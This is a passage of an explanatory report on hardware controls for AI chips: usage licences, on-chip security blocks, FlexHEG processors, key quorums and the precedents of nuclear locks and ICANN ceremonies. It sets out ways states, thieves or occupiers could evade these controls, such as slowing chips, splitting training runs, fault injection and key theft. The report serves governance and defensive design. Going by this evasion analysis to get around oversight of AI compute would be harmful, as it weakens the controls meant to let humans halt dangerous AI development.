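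Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to running time. However, the holder can make a licence last longer by slowing the chip. At half speed, the licence for 10¹⁵ cycles lasts almost two weeks instead of one. The chip does no more work in total, so a holder using it for a large training run gains little. The extra time matters more if the danger is an AI system attacking other computers, since two weeks of slow hacking could be worse than one week at full speed.

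The end date is even less certain if the licence counts operations, because an idle chip performs few or none and its allowance could last for months while the power stays on. An authoriser that refused renewal would know how much more work each chip could do, but not when the chip would stop. For these licences, the figures in the table are the shortest possible times.

When the aim is to limit training, a licence for a set number of operations has an advantage over one for a set running time. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model will be. Running time is a poorer guide, since a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. The authoriser could grant enough operations for a research project and require a new application for anything larger.

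The regulator must then decide which operations count towards the limit. Chips handle floating-point numbers (which have a movable decimal point) and integers in separate circuits, and AI programs can use either. A licence that limited only floating-point work would not restrict a model that ran on integers. A limit on data sent between chips would mainly restrict large jobs spread across many chips, and would barely affect a small company with one server. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that tracking several quantities would make tampering harder and let regulators adjust as AI methods change. But regulators would have to write more rules, and chip makers would have to protect more circuits.

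### Licences as an international pause

If most advanced chips needed usage licences, an international body could halt AI development by refusing to renew them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include this in their plan for a "Compute Pause Button". One of them works with PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models.

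Under this plan, a national regulator or treaty body would set a quota of computation for each chip. In normal times, it could renew licences automatically. It would refuse to renew them if the risk from AI rose, or if a chip reached a prohibited country or a banned organisation. To end the resulting pause, it would issue licences again. Licences can be delivered on a drive, so the rule could also cover machines with no internet connection.

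Other proposals use licence renewal to make countries report what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip might have to disclose its activity or location to obtain its next licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an option in which chips send regular records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time. A country that hid its records would lose some or all use of its chips, even if inspectors never found the building that housed them.

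A quota on each chip does not limit the size of a training run, however. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁵ operations, a figure that often appears in regulatory proposals, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. One chip performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so about 16,500 chips running at full speed would reach the ceiling in that time. But 16,500 chips working separately for different customers would use the same allowances, so the authoriser would need to know which chips were working together.

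A developer could also split a large run into smaller pieces that each stay under the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues note this problem with caps on computation and suggest limits on cluster size or central licence servers as possible remedies. The cap would also need regular revision, because better training methods produce equally capable models with less computation.

An authoriser that refused every renewal would not need to identify large training runs, but it would stop hospitals' diagnostic tools along with the training of new models. For a narrower pause, it would need to know what each chip was used for and detect owners who declared hospital use but trained models instead.

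The near-term version, licensing in firmware, is also weakest against governments, the parties that a treaty most needs to bind. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate it as easy to introduce but low in resistance to tampering, and warn that well-resourced attackers might defeat it or forge licences. Governments have more money, equipment and time for this than almost anyone else. A treaty that relied on firmware licensing would need inspections to detect altered chips.

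A country with enough older chips that lack licensing mechanisms could keep training AI models throughout a pause. Chip makers are producing growing numbers of accelerators without these mechanisms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that this stock becomes harder to govern the longer the mechanisms take to develop. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip controls, once developed, would take another four years to spread widely.

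The plan is modelled partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty failed to restrain North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. They also say their plan depends on political will, international cooperation and technical progress that they cannot assume. Usage licences would give an AI treaty one advantage over the nuclear one. A country that expelled the inspectors would still need new licences, and its licensed chips would stop when their allowances ran out unless its engineers had found a way around the checks.

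## Building the off-switch into the chip's circuits

A licence check in firmware runs in one place, so an attacker has only one check to defeat. Petrie's 2025 design repeats the check, ideally in several different forms, in thousands of small circuits called security blocks spread throughout the accelerator. Each block exchanges its own nonces and licences with the authoriser, keeps its own allowance, and stops one small part of the chip's work when that allowance reaches zero.

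That part can be very simple. Petrie's examples include a circuit that adds numbers and a switch that routes data inside the chip, left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. The block only has to stop adding or routing, and the resulting errors spoil the larger calculation. It does not have to detect what program is running or whether anyone is misusing the chip.

### Why repetition helps the defender

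Petrie argues that security blocks remove an attacker's usual advantage of needing only one way into a computer system, because unlocking one block achieves little while the others stay locked. The attacker must also keep the chip working. Each block's security circuit can sit right beside the transistors that do the useful work, so a slip may destroy the function the attacker wanted to unlock.

Suppose that a method of defeating a block works with probability p and otherwise ruins the logic beside it, and that success on one block does not affect the next. For a chip with n blocks,

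chance of unlocking the whole chip = pⁿ

If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating the lock on any one block, the chance of defeating all the locks is about 37% with 1,000 blocks and about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000.

This calculation assumes that an attacker must defeat every block. Petrie's paper says this in one place but refers to "the majority" in another, and the number would depend on the chip's layout. Manufacturers already sell large chips with a few defective cores switched off, so if each block controlled only its own core, an attacker could unlock some of the cores and run the chip more slowly. Designers could prevent this by putting blocks on paths that all the cores share, such as the links to memory.

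### Size and message traffic

Most of a block consists of the circuit that verifies signatures. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. On a chip like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors,

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors = 0.5% of the chip

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget for each block, because protection against interference and eavesdropping also takes up space. The signature circuit leaves only about 4,000 for everything else. But the chip has room for larger blocks. Even at four times the size, 10,000 of them would occupy only 2% of it.

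Repetition also increases the amount of data the chip must send. At each renewal, a chip with 10,000 blocks sends out 10,000 nonces of 128 bits, or 160 kilobytes. (Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with closer to 1,000 blocks.) This is a small amount, but a site that keeps its machines offline to protect secrets may object to letting any data out, especially random-looking numbers that could hide stolen information.

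The authoriser's workload grows in the same way. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the 20,000 daily renewals calculated earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster become 200 million signatures a day, or about 2,300 a second. Automated equipment could produce them, but people could not approve each one.

### Checking the replay estimate

An attacker could reuse an old licence if a block happened to generate the same nonce again. To estimate the odds, Petrie counts the licences that an authoriser might issue over five years to a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, at two licences per block per day:

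1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The paper gives the total as 36 × 10¹², which is about ten times too high for these factors but would be right for chips with 10,000 blocks. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected total and about 1 in 10²⁵ with the printed one.

The conclusion holds because both chances are negligible. Suppose an attacker had 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, and made every block generate new nonces every second for a year. Using the less favourable figure, the chance of even one match would be about 1 in 3 billion. That match would unlock one block for one licence period.

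The estimate assumes the nonces are truly random. A faulty or rigged generator that favoured certain values would make repeats far more likely, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

### Blocks that rely on different assumptions

If a chip had ten thousand identical blocks, an attacker who found a design flaw in one could exploit it in all of them. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip.

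| Version | How the block checks permission | What it protects against | Its own weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Random nonce and public-key signature | Theft of secrets from the chip, which holds none | A biased random number generator or a broken signature method |
| No random numbers | Nonce made from the block's identity and a count of licences used | A biased random number generator | The count needs a high-voltage supply that an attacker might disable |
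| No public-key cryptography | Secret key shared with the authoriser | Quantum computers that could forge common signatures | An attacker might extract the key from the chip |
| No cryptography | Selected bits of a long shared secret | Flaws in cryptographic methods or circuits | Each licence reveals part of the secret |

The version without random numbers records each licence in an antifuse, a tiny connection that a chip can make once but not undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. In the version with shared keys, each block should have a different key, so that extracting one key does not unlock the other blocks.

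The version without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has a copy. For each licence, the block requests 50 of them, chosen at random. Petrie assumes roughly 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone who had recorded them all would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year. That estimate is optimistic, because some requests would by chance include many more known bits and so take less time to guess. Storing a longer secret would compensate for this.

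These last blocks would use monthly licences to limit how much of the secret they reveal. On a chip that also had blocks with daily licences, the monthly blocks would serve as a fallback, stopping the chip within about a month if someone learned to forge signatures.

### A secret billion-dollar project and an open state effort

Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who unlocked a handful after months of work would not defeat that aim. The blocks must also not let anyone disable a legitimate owner's chips, leak data or alter calculations.

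The main threat Petrie considers is a secret private project with $1 billion to spend. Divided among 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that is $100,000 per chip, or $10 per block. This would not pay for much delicate laboratory work on individual blocks, so the project would probably look for a flaw that many blocks shared. Secrecy would also limit its staff. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect companies that secretly evade domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers.

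A harder test is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. It may have helped design or manufacture them, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts searching for a flaw they could exploit on every chip. Ansari thinks editing thousands of chips individually would be implausibly expensive even for a state, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious danger.

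A program might try to use only parts of the chip that no block controls, so Petrie proposes that engineers audit the layout to confirm that several blocks control every path. Attackers can also disturb a circuit with voltage changes or lasers to try to make it skip a check. This is unreliable even against one circuit, and Petrie suggests making it harder by having the blocks check at random moments and reset their allowances when they detect a disturbance.

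Specialist laboratories can physically edit a chip's wiring, but the features of an advanced chip are smaller than the most common editing tools can resolve, and an attacker would have to make thousands of edits without damaging nearby logic. None of these measures would help if someone stole the authoriser's signing key.

### Chips that thieves unplug and move

Suppose thieves take 1,000 accelerators from a data centre and install them in another country. The chips restart with no allowance, and the blocks reject licences saved from the old site because they contain old nonces. The authoriser does not have to find the chips or even know about the theft, as long as it does not license them again.

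The thieves might seek new licences through an accomplice who operates other chips legally. In the main design, a nonce is a random number that does not show which chip produced it, so the authoriser could sign requests from stolen chips by mistake. The authoriser could limit the damage by giving each customer only enough licences for the chips it is known to own. The accomplice would then have to leave one of its own chips idle for every stolen chip it helped to run. Blocks with their own identity or secret key would prevent even this exchange, because each licence would work on only one chip.

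The reset also affects honest operators, who need new licences every time they power a chip off and on. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. Not every interruption would cut power to the chips, but an operator on this scale would need an authoriser that responded promptly at all hours.

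### Chips that an occupier keeps running

Suppose soldiers occupy a data centre with 100,000 chips and keep the power on. The authoriser refuses all further licences. With the seven-day licences described earlier, chips that run constantly keep working for another 4.5 days on average, which gives the occupiers about 450,000 chip-days of computation.

They could make this last much longer by using only a few chips at a time, because idle chips keep an allowance that counts operations. If a finished model needs 100 chips, the occupiers could in principle run it for

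450,000 chip-days ÷ 100 chips = 4,500 days

or about 12 years, as long as the idle chips never lost power. In practice, faults would reset some of the chips sooner. Designers could close this gap by making the allowance fall with running time as well as with operations, so that idle chips would also expire within days.

Staff could prevent this second case by pressing the emergency power-off button before leaving. Even a brief power loss sets every allowance to zero, so the chips would need new licences to work again once power returned.

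The authoriser also has to know that a seizure has happened. If the occupiers force the staff to continue submitting ordinary requests, the authoriser may keep renewing the licences.

### A programmable processor beside the accelerator

Security blocks allow or refuse a chip's work regardless of its purpose. A related proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would let the hardware apply more detailed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a small programmable computer, the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator in a protective enclosure. The processor would read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and encrypt data that leaves. If someone breached the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could also disable the accelerator.

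The guarantee processor could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size, or prevent the accelerator from working outside an approved area. Processors in different devices could exchange signed records and add up the computation across a cluster. An authority might then stop a large training run without affecting a hospital's diagnostic tools.

Such rules can work only as well as the software that recognises what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne prefer to have developers declare each step of a calculation while the guarantee processor checks a sample of the declarations, though they say this method still needs significant research. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on both security and the sophistication of the rules.

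Ansari says it is an open question how much passing all data through the guarantee processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate the effect of the encryption alone. On an H100, encrypting the ordinary connection to the rest of the server would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, encrypting the fast links between accelerators about 3%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory about 11%.

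Engineers could add a version of FlexHEG to existing machines, which gives it a practical advantage over security blocks. Petrie and Aarne's leading option is to replace or reprogram the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster. The card could check traffic between servers directly and read the accelerator's memory, but a sophisticated attacker might falsify the memory readings. The card would also be easier to separate from the accelerator than a circuit on the same chip.

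FlexHEG may also be slower as an off-switch for seized chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might have to install an update every three months or stop working, though the rules could shorten this interval. The device would measure the interval with a secure clock or a count of cycles, so unplugging the machine would not necessarily end its permission to run. A stolen accelerator could keep working until the deadline unless its rules also required it to prove its location.

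Ansari notes that an enclosure is easier to harden against attack than blocks spread across a chip, but that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne cannot estimate the cost per device, but they think states can probably break into the best enclosures now available. A chip could combine the two designs. The guarantee processor would apply detailed rules, and the security blocks would stop the chip if someone bypassed the processor.

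### How close these designs are to production

In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Hardware off-switches and FlexHEG both fall into the research and development category, which covers ideas without working prototypes. Suspending a cloud customer's account is already deployable.

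Some engineering work has begun. Petrie's current projects at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, include building off-switches for AI accelerators, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile, *James Petrie*. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, which tests monitoring, not shutdown. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a switch that disables or slows a GPU system when an outside monitor sends a 64-byte authenticated message. Because this message is a stop command, whoever holds the hardware could try to block it. Nobody appears to have manufactured an accelerator with thousands of security blocks.

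*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes slowing AI programs by restricting the chip's access to its own memory, because shutting down the whole chip also stops harmless work. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, the strongest restrictions cut performance by up to 80% and took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. The proposal assumes that attackers cannot alter the chip, so the results provide little evidence about whether it would work on hardware that a hostile state has seized.

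Even a successful prototype would take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new circuits to all leading accelerators would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Slower growth in chip production would lengthen the wait. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that existing data-centre chips will keep working through a long transition. Many could run trained models long after they had become too slow for the largest training runs.

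Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. No working prototype existed as of April 2026, so that target looks unachievable, and many of those data centres will probably open with unmodified chips.

Manufacturers also have to consider reliability, because repeating the block across a chip makes accidental failures more likely as well as making attacks harder. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, and one failure could ruin a chip, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail each year, or 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Petrie expects the methods chip makers use for other repeated circuits to reduce this risk, but a buyer would want evidence from manufactured chips.

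Buyers and governments would also need to trust the supply chain. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then dismantling and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If someone had altered 1% of a batch, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among 80 billion transistors and check that the public key built into the blocks belonged to the agreed authoriser.

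## Who holds the keys, and how many must agree

A security block lets its chip run for anyone who can supply licences with a valid signature. It cannot check whether the signer still holds office, won an election or obeyed a court. A law may name a regulator as the authorised operator, but the regulator controls the chips only while it alone can use the private key that signs the licences.

Someone therefore has to turn the legal definition into working rules that specify who receives a key, when they may sign with it, how it passes to a successor, and what happens if thieves copy it. The chip proposals mostly leave these rules undefined. Petrie puts authorisation decisions outside the scope of the security-block design, and Ansari lists key management among the unsolved questions for any scheme in which several parties jointly control chips.

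### Splitting a key among several holders

If one person holds the key, anyone who steals it, or who bribes or threatens the holder, can gain control of every chip. The usual remedy is a quorum, in which at least k of the n key holders must sign an order. A chip can enforce this rule.

With a multisignature, the chip stores a public key for each of the n holders and counts the valid signatures. Anyone can see who signed. But the chip must check several signatures instead of one, and it needs a new public key to accept a new holder.

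With a threshold signature, the chip stores only one public key, and each holder has a share of the matching private key. Any k holders can jointly produce an ordinary signature.

The shares rely on a fact from school geometry, that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to use it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and gives the holders the line's height at positions 1, 2 and 3:

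share = 7 + 4 × position = 11, 15 and 19

Any two holders can reconstruct the line and read its height at position 0, which is 7. One holder cannot, because lines through a single point can have any height at position 0. To require a larger number of holders, k, the computer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits and a form of arithmetic in which fewer than k shares reveal nothing. In threshold signing, the holders' devices combine partial results, so the whole private key never has to exist in one place.

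This method also allows replacing a holder without changing the chips. With a new slope of 9, the shares become 16, 25 and 34, but the secret is still 7, so the public key still works. An old share combined with a new one gives the wrong answer (11 and 25 lead to −3). But two old shares would still give 7, so the remaining holders must destroy their old ones.

Threshold signatures suit Petrie's blocks, which have little spare room and a public key that nobody can change after manufacture. But the signature does not show which holders took part, so after a wrongful licence, investigators would have to rely on the holders' own records.

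### How many must agree

A quorum for permission also determines how many holders it takes to stop the chips. If r holders refuse, n − r remain, and they can issue licences as long as there are at least k of them. Permission therefore fails when n − r is less than k, which first happens at

r = n − k + 1

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the number of votes needed to block a decision as n − k, where k of the n key holders must agree, but the correct number is n − k + 1. In a 3-of-5 quorum, if two holders refuse, the other three can still sign, so it takes three refusals to stop the chips.

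Suppose that each of the five keys has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that thieves obtain at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Suppose also that each holder is unavailable 10% of the time. Permission fails when at least three are unavailable at once, and the same formula gives

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

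The table repeats both calculations for the other possible quorums.

| Holders who must sign | Refusers who can stop the chips | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Share of time with too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 41% |

A larger quorum protects against theft but makes accidental shutdowns more likely. The 0.86% comes to about 75 hours a year, most of which would do no harm. If chips renew seven-day licences with two days left, as in the earlier example, they would begin to stop only if too few holders were available for more than two days in a row. Requiring all five holders would make accidental shutdowns much more likely.

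These figures assume that each key is compromised independently of the others. If all five holders use the same model of signing device, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that exposes every key, the chance of losing a quorum rises nearly tenfold, from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A contractor who maintains three of the devices creates a similar risk.

Holders in the same country are not independent of each other. If three of the five are subject to one government, that government can decide the outcome by ordering all three to sign or all three to refuse, whatever the other two do. A government with power over only two needs a third holder to cooperate. Holders can also fail together without being coerced, for example by taking the same public holiday or trusting the same mistaken report.

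### Stopping, permitting and restarting

An authority may want a stop to be easier to obtain than permission to run, because a few days of lost computing usually do less harm than a catastrophe. Usage licences alone do not allow this, since the number of holders who must approve a licence also determines how many refusals will stop the chips. Raising the quorum from three of five holders to four would let two worried holders stop the chips, but the chips could also stop because two holders were on leave.

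With a separate stop command, an absent key holder would count neither for nor against a stop. The command would have its own key, and two of the five holders might be enough to send it.

The drawback is that thieves need only two keys to shut down every connected chip, which has a 2.3% chance of happening in the table. The other three holders could reverse a malicious stop by signing new licences, but hospitals and banks would lose service in the meantime.

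A restart after a real emergency may warrant a higher quorum than a routine renewal, because someone has already found evidence of danger. But the allowance in one of Petrie's blocks is zero after either an emergency stop or a power cut, so the block cannot distinguish between them. If three holders can sign an ordinary licence, they can use one to restart the chip even if a rule says four must approve. To enforce the rule in hardware, the chip would need a lasting record of the emergency stop and a second public key for lifting it.

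Aarne and Petrie's plan for FlexHEG, a programmable processor that enforces rules on an accelerator, sets a higher quorum for changing the rules than for extending them. A small group of major states or blocs would act as "approvers", and all of them would have to sign any change. If negotiations on the next version failed, a majority, or even a single approver, could extend the current one before it expired.

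The lower quorum for extensions is meant to prevent blackmail. If extensions also needed unanimity, one approver could demand concessions by threatening to let every device lock down. The threat would be especially strong from a state that had secretly learned to bypass the lock on its own chips.

A very low quorum for extensions creates the opposite problem, because an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips report which version they run, and building signing devices that number every approval so that they cannot produce two conflicting ones, though they leave the details of such devices to further research. A majority rule also doesn't end the blackmail if there are only three approvers, because any two can make demands of the third.

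### Dismissals, elections, bankruptcies and threats

Dismissing an official causes little difficulty if the key belongs to the office. The ministry keeps it in a hardware security module, cancels the official's login and gives the successor a new one. If the official personally held a share of the key, on a smart card for example, the other holders can issue new shares and destroy their old ones, which makes the card useless. A dismissal is harder to handle if the official claims it was unlawful. The rules need to specify in advance who signs while a court decides, because the chips' allowances will keep running down.

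A newly elected government can take over in the same way. But after a coup or a disputed election, two people may claim the same office, and the chips will run for whichever one controls the signing device. Key holders in other countries could refuse to sign until they were satisfied that the claimant was legitimate. That would keep a usurper from using the chips for long, but it would also give foreigners a say in who governs.

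Private companies may hold keys too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a chip's producer could administer the licences on a regulator's behalf. If the producer went bankrupt and its staff left, nobody would sign new licences, and customers' chips would stop as their existing ones ran out. A liquidator, whose job is to raise money for creditors, might instead sell the signing business to a buyer the regulator would not have chosen. The regulator could guard against both by leaving a backup of the key with an independent custodian and naming a successor in the contract. Legislation could also exclude the key from the assets that creditors can claim.

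Threats are harder to deal with, because a coerced signature is as valid as a free one. With a 3-of-5 quorum, captors have to reach three people, whether they want to unlock the chips or stop them, which is much harder if the holders live in different countries. Some alarm systems accept a second code that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. A signing device could accept a similar code and alert the other holders, who would then withhold their part of the signature.

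### Stolen and destroyed keys

Thieves who obtain enough shares of the signing key can sign unlimited licences. If a chip's public key is fixed in its circuit to stop attackers from substituting their own, the authorities cannot replace it after a theft, and the chip will accept the thieves' licences for as long as it works.

Petrie's main safeguards are quorums, hardware security modules and strict control of the rooms where the keys are kept. The design also gives different batches of chips different keys. With ten batches, one stolen key would release only a tenth of the chips. This helps only if the holders store the keys separately, because otherwise a burglar could take all ten at once.

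A chip could also contain a spare public key and a one-time fuse that disables the first key when the chip receives an order signed with the spare's private key. But a smuggler who had both the chips and the stolen key would not deliver that order, so cancelling a key this way would work only on chips whose owners cooperated or that the authority could still connect to.

An attacker who wants a mass shutdown has to steal a stop key, if there is one, or keep licences from arriving. Stealing the licensing key does not let anyone switch chips off, but Petrie warns that deleting every copy of it would disable them permanently. With a 3-of-5 quorum, destroying three shares and their backups would be enough. Seven-day licences would keep some chips running for up to a week, but the authorities could not use that time to install a new key if the chips cannot accept one.

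Petrie therefore recommends several encrypted backups in different places, but each backup gives thieves another target. If every holder in the earlier example kept one unencrypted backup, and each copy had the same 5% chance of theft, the chance of thieves getting a quorum would rise from 0.12% to about 0.8%. Encryption lowers that risk as long as the holder keeps the password apart from the backup.

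An attacker could also cut communications. The long licences and emergency deliveries described earlier would help, but a quorum needs more such planning than a single authoriser, because the holders must reach one another as well as the chips. Isolating any three of five holders would have the same effect as three refusals.

### Locks on nuclear weapons in allied countries

Governments have faced a version of this problem since the early 1960s, when the United States was stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more until there were plans to fit them with coded locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and about a deranged individual firing one.

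The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. These locks became known as permissive action links. An attached memorandum from Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, lists four things such a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

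1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. make the weapon unusable if an organised group or a foreign power seized it.

Wiesner wrote that fully achieving the fourth aim would require more work on mechanisms that destroy the weapon if anyone tries to bypass the lock. AI chips pose the same problem when a government seizes them.

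The memorandum also separates the lock from who knows the code. Commanders could keep the code at any level, or even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would leave the weapon as ready for use as it had been without a lock. Likewise, an AI chip with excellent security blocks would offer little central control if every data-centre manager had a signing key.

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for control by several parties, and describe them as needing several authorised people. But the lock only checks a code. The need for more than one person comes from the administrative controls on the weapons, in particular the two-person rule. The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls the locks "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls".

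The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines its version of the two-person rule as ensuring that "no lone individual has unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, for example, two officers must turn separate keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects well against one rogue officer but much less against a bad order from above, because both officers answer to the same commanders. Giving the AI shutdown keys to two officials in one ministry would have the same weakness.

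The nuclear locks also guard against duress. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists "rogue (or pressured)" American troops among the people the locks are meant to stop. Soldiers who do not know the code cannot give it up under threat. The AI equivalent would be to keep every key share away from the data centres, so that an occupying force would find nobody there who could sign.

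The comparison fails in other respects. A nuclear weapon can serve its purpose even if it stays locked for its entire life, but a chip is useful only while it runs, so it needs fresh permission every few days. The United States also owned the weapons and had its own guards beside them, whereas AI chips mostly belong to the companies that use them and have no foreign guards.

According to Bellovin's *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, later permissive action links disable the warhead after too many wrong codes. If an AI chip copied this feature, anyone who could send it messages could shut it down with a stream of false licences. Petrie's block without cryptography instead waits a second between attempts, which slows guessing without giving an attacker a new way to disable the chip.

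### Key ceremonies for the internet's root zone

Computers use the internet's root zone, its top-level directory, to find the servers for addresses ending in .com, .uk and so on. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries, and these signatures all ultimately depend on one private key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps this key in hardware security modules at two sites, in California and Virginia.

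Four times a year, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a key ceremony. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and the module works only if at least three take part. Another seven people hold shares of the key that unlocks the encrypted backup, and recovering the backup would take five of them. By the formula above, five absent volunteers would prevent a ceremony, and three share holders could prevent a recovery by refusing. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the records, so outsiders can check that nobody signed anything extra.

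The volunteers use the root key to sign a set of working keys, which another organisation uses for routine signing over the following three months, so the volunteers do not approve each change to the directory. AI licensing would need something similar, because a large cluster of chips with security blocks could need thousands of signatures a second. A quorum could meet every month to approve a working key, and automated equipment would then sign the licences. Each block would have to check two signatures, one on the working key and one on the licence. An intruder who took over the automated equipment could issue licences until the working key expired.

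The ceremonies have survived some mundane failures. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony for several days until a locksmith drilled through the lock. When the pandemic prevented travel two months later, volunteers sent in the keys to their deposit boxes, and the staff prepared enough signatures for nine months instead of three. Neither event interrupted the internet, because the existing signatures were still valid. An AI authoriser could also prepare long-lasting licences, but chips with nine-month licences would be almost impossible to stop.

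ICANN first replaced the DNS root key in October 2018, a year later than planned, because measurements suggested that some network operators' software was not ready for the new key. Operators could update that software to accept a new key, but a key hardwired into a chip cannot be updated.

The larger difference is that holders of AI keys might have to choose between stopping a hospital's software and letting a dangerous system run, with governments and companies pressing them from both sides. Root-zone volunteers witness a routine procedure that almost everyone wants to succeed. Both ICANN sites are also in the United States, so one country's courts and police can reach all the equipment, wherever the volunteers live. Rival states would probably not accept that arrangement for their AI chips.

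### Regulators and states as joint key holders

Several proposals would divide control of AI chips among institutions that do not fully trust one another. Sastry and colleagues describe a shared "start switch" that would let chips begin a large training run only after every party had signed it. Within one country, the parties might include regulators, independent auditors and an international body. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that chips could require signed messages from N of M "governors". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the states that make advanced chips form a Secure Chips Agreement, and says they could require shared control as a built-in feature.

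Approving individual training runs is harder than renewing a chip's general permission, because the key holders need to know what they are approving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that such a system would take two to five years to develop and notes that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms. Companies and governments would be reluctant to show these to a rival that held a key. Sastry and colleagues hope that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but they say this needs more research.

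Ansari found no prototype of shared control over training runs and rates the idea as speculative. Nobody has settled who would choose the key holders, what should happen if one does not respond, or how much delay the approvals would add.

If every keyholder must approve a training run, the most cautious holder sets the limit. Aarne and Petrie's plan instead requires every holder to approve a new restriction, so the holder most tolerant of risk sets the limit. Aarne and Petrie accept this because the requirement makes it hard for a few states to impose rules for their own political ends.

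A majority vote would be faster, but it would let the majority act against a single member. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They expect every major state to insist on enough votes to protect itself, which in practice would restore the veto. Smaller states could share one key as a bloc.

A veto would be most harmful if one state found a way to free its own chips from the controls. It could then refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, while every other state remained bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this might make the arrangement unacceptable to important states. That risk is a strong reason to let a supermajority approve security fixes, even if changes to the rules need everyone's consent.

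### Using the switch to take or keep power

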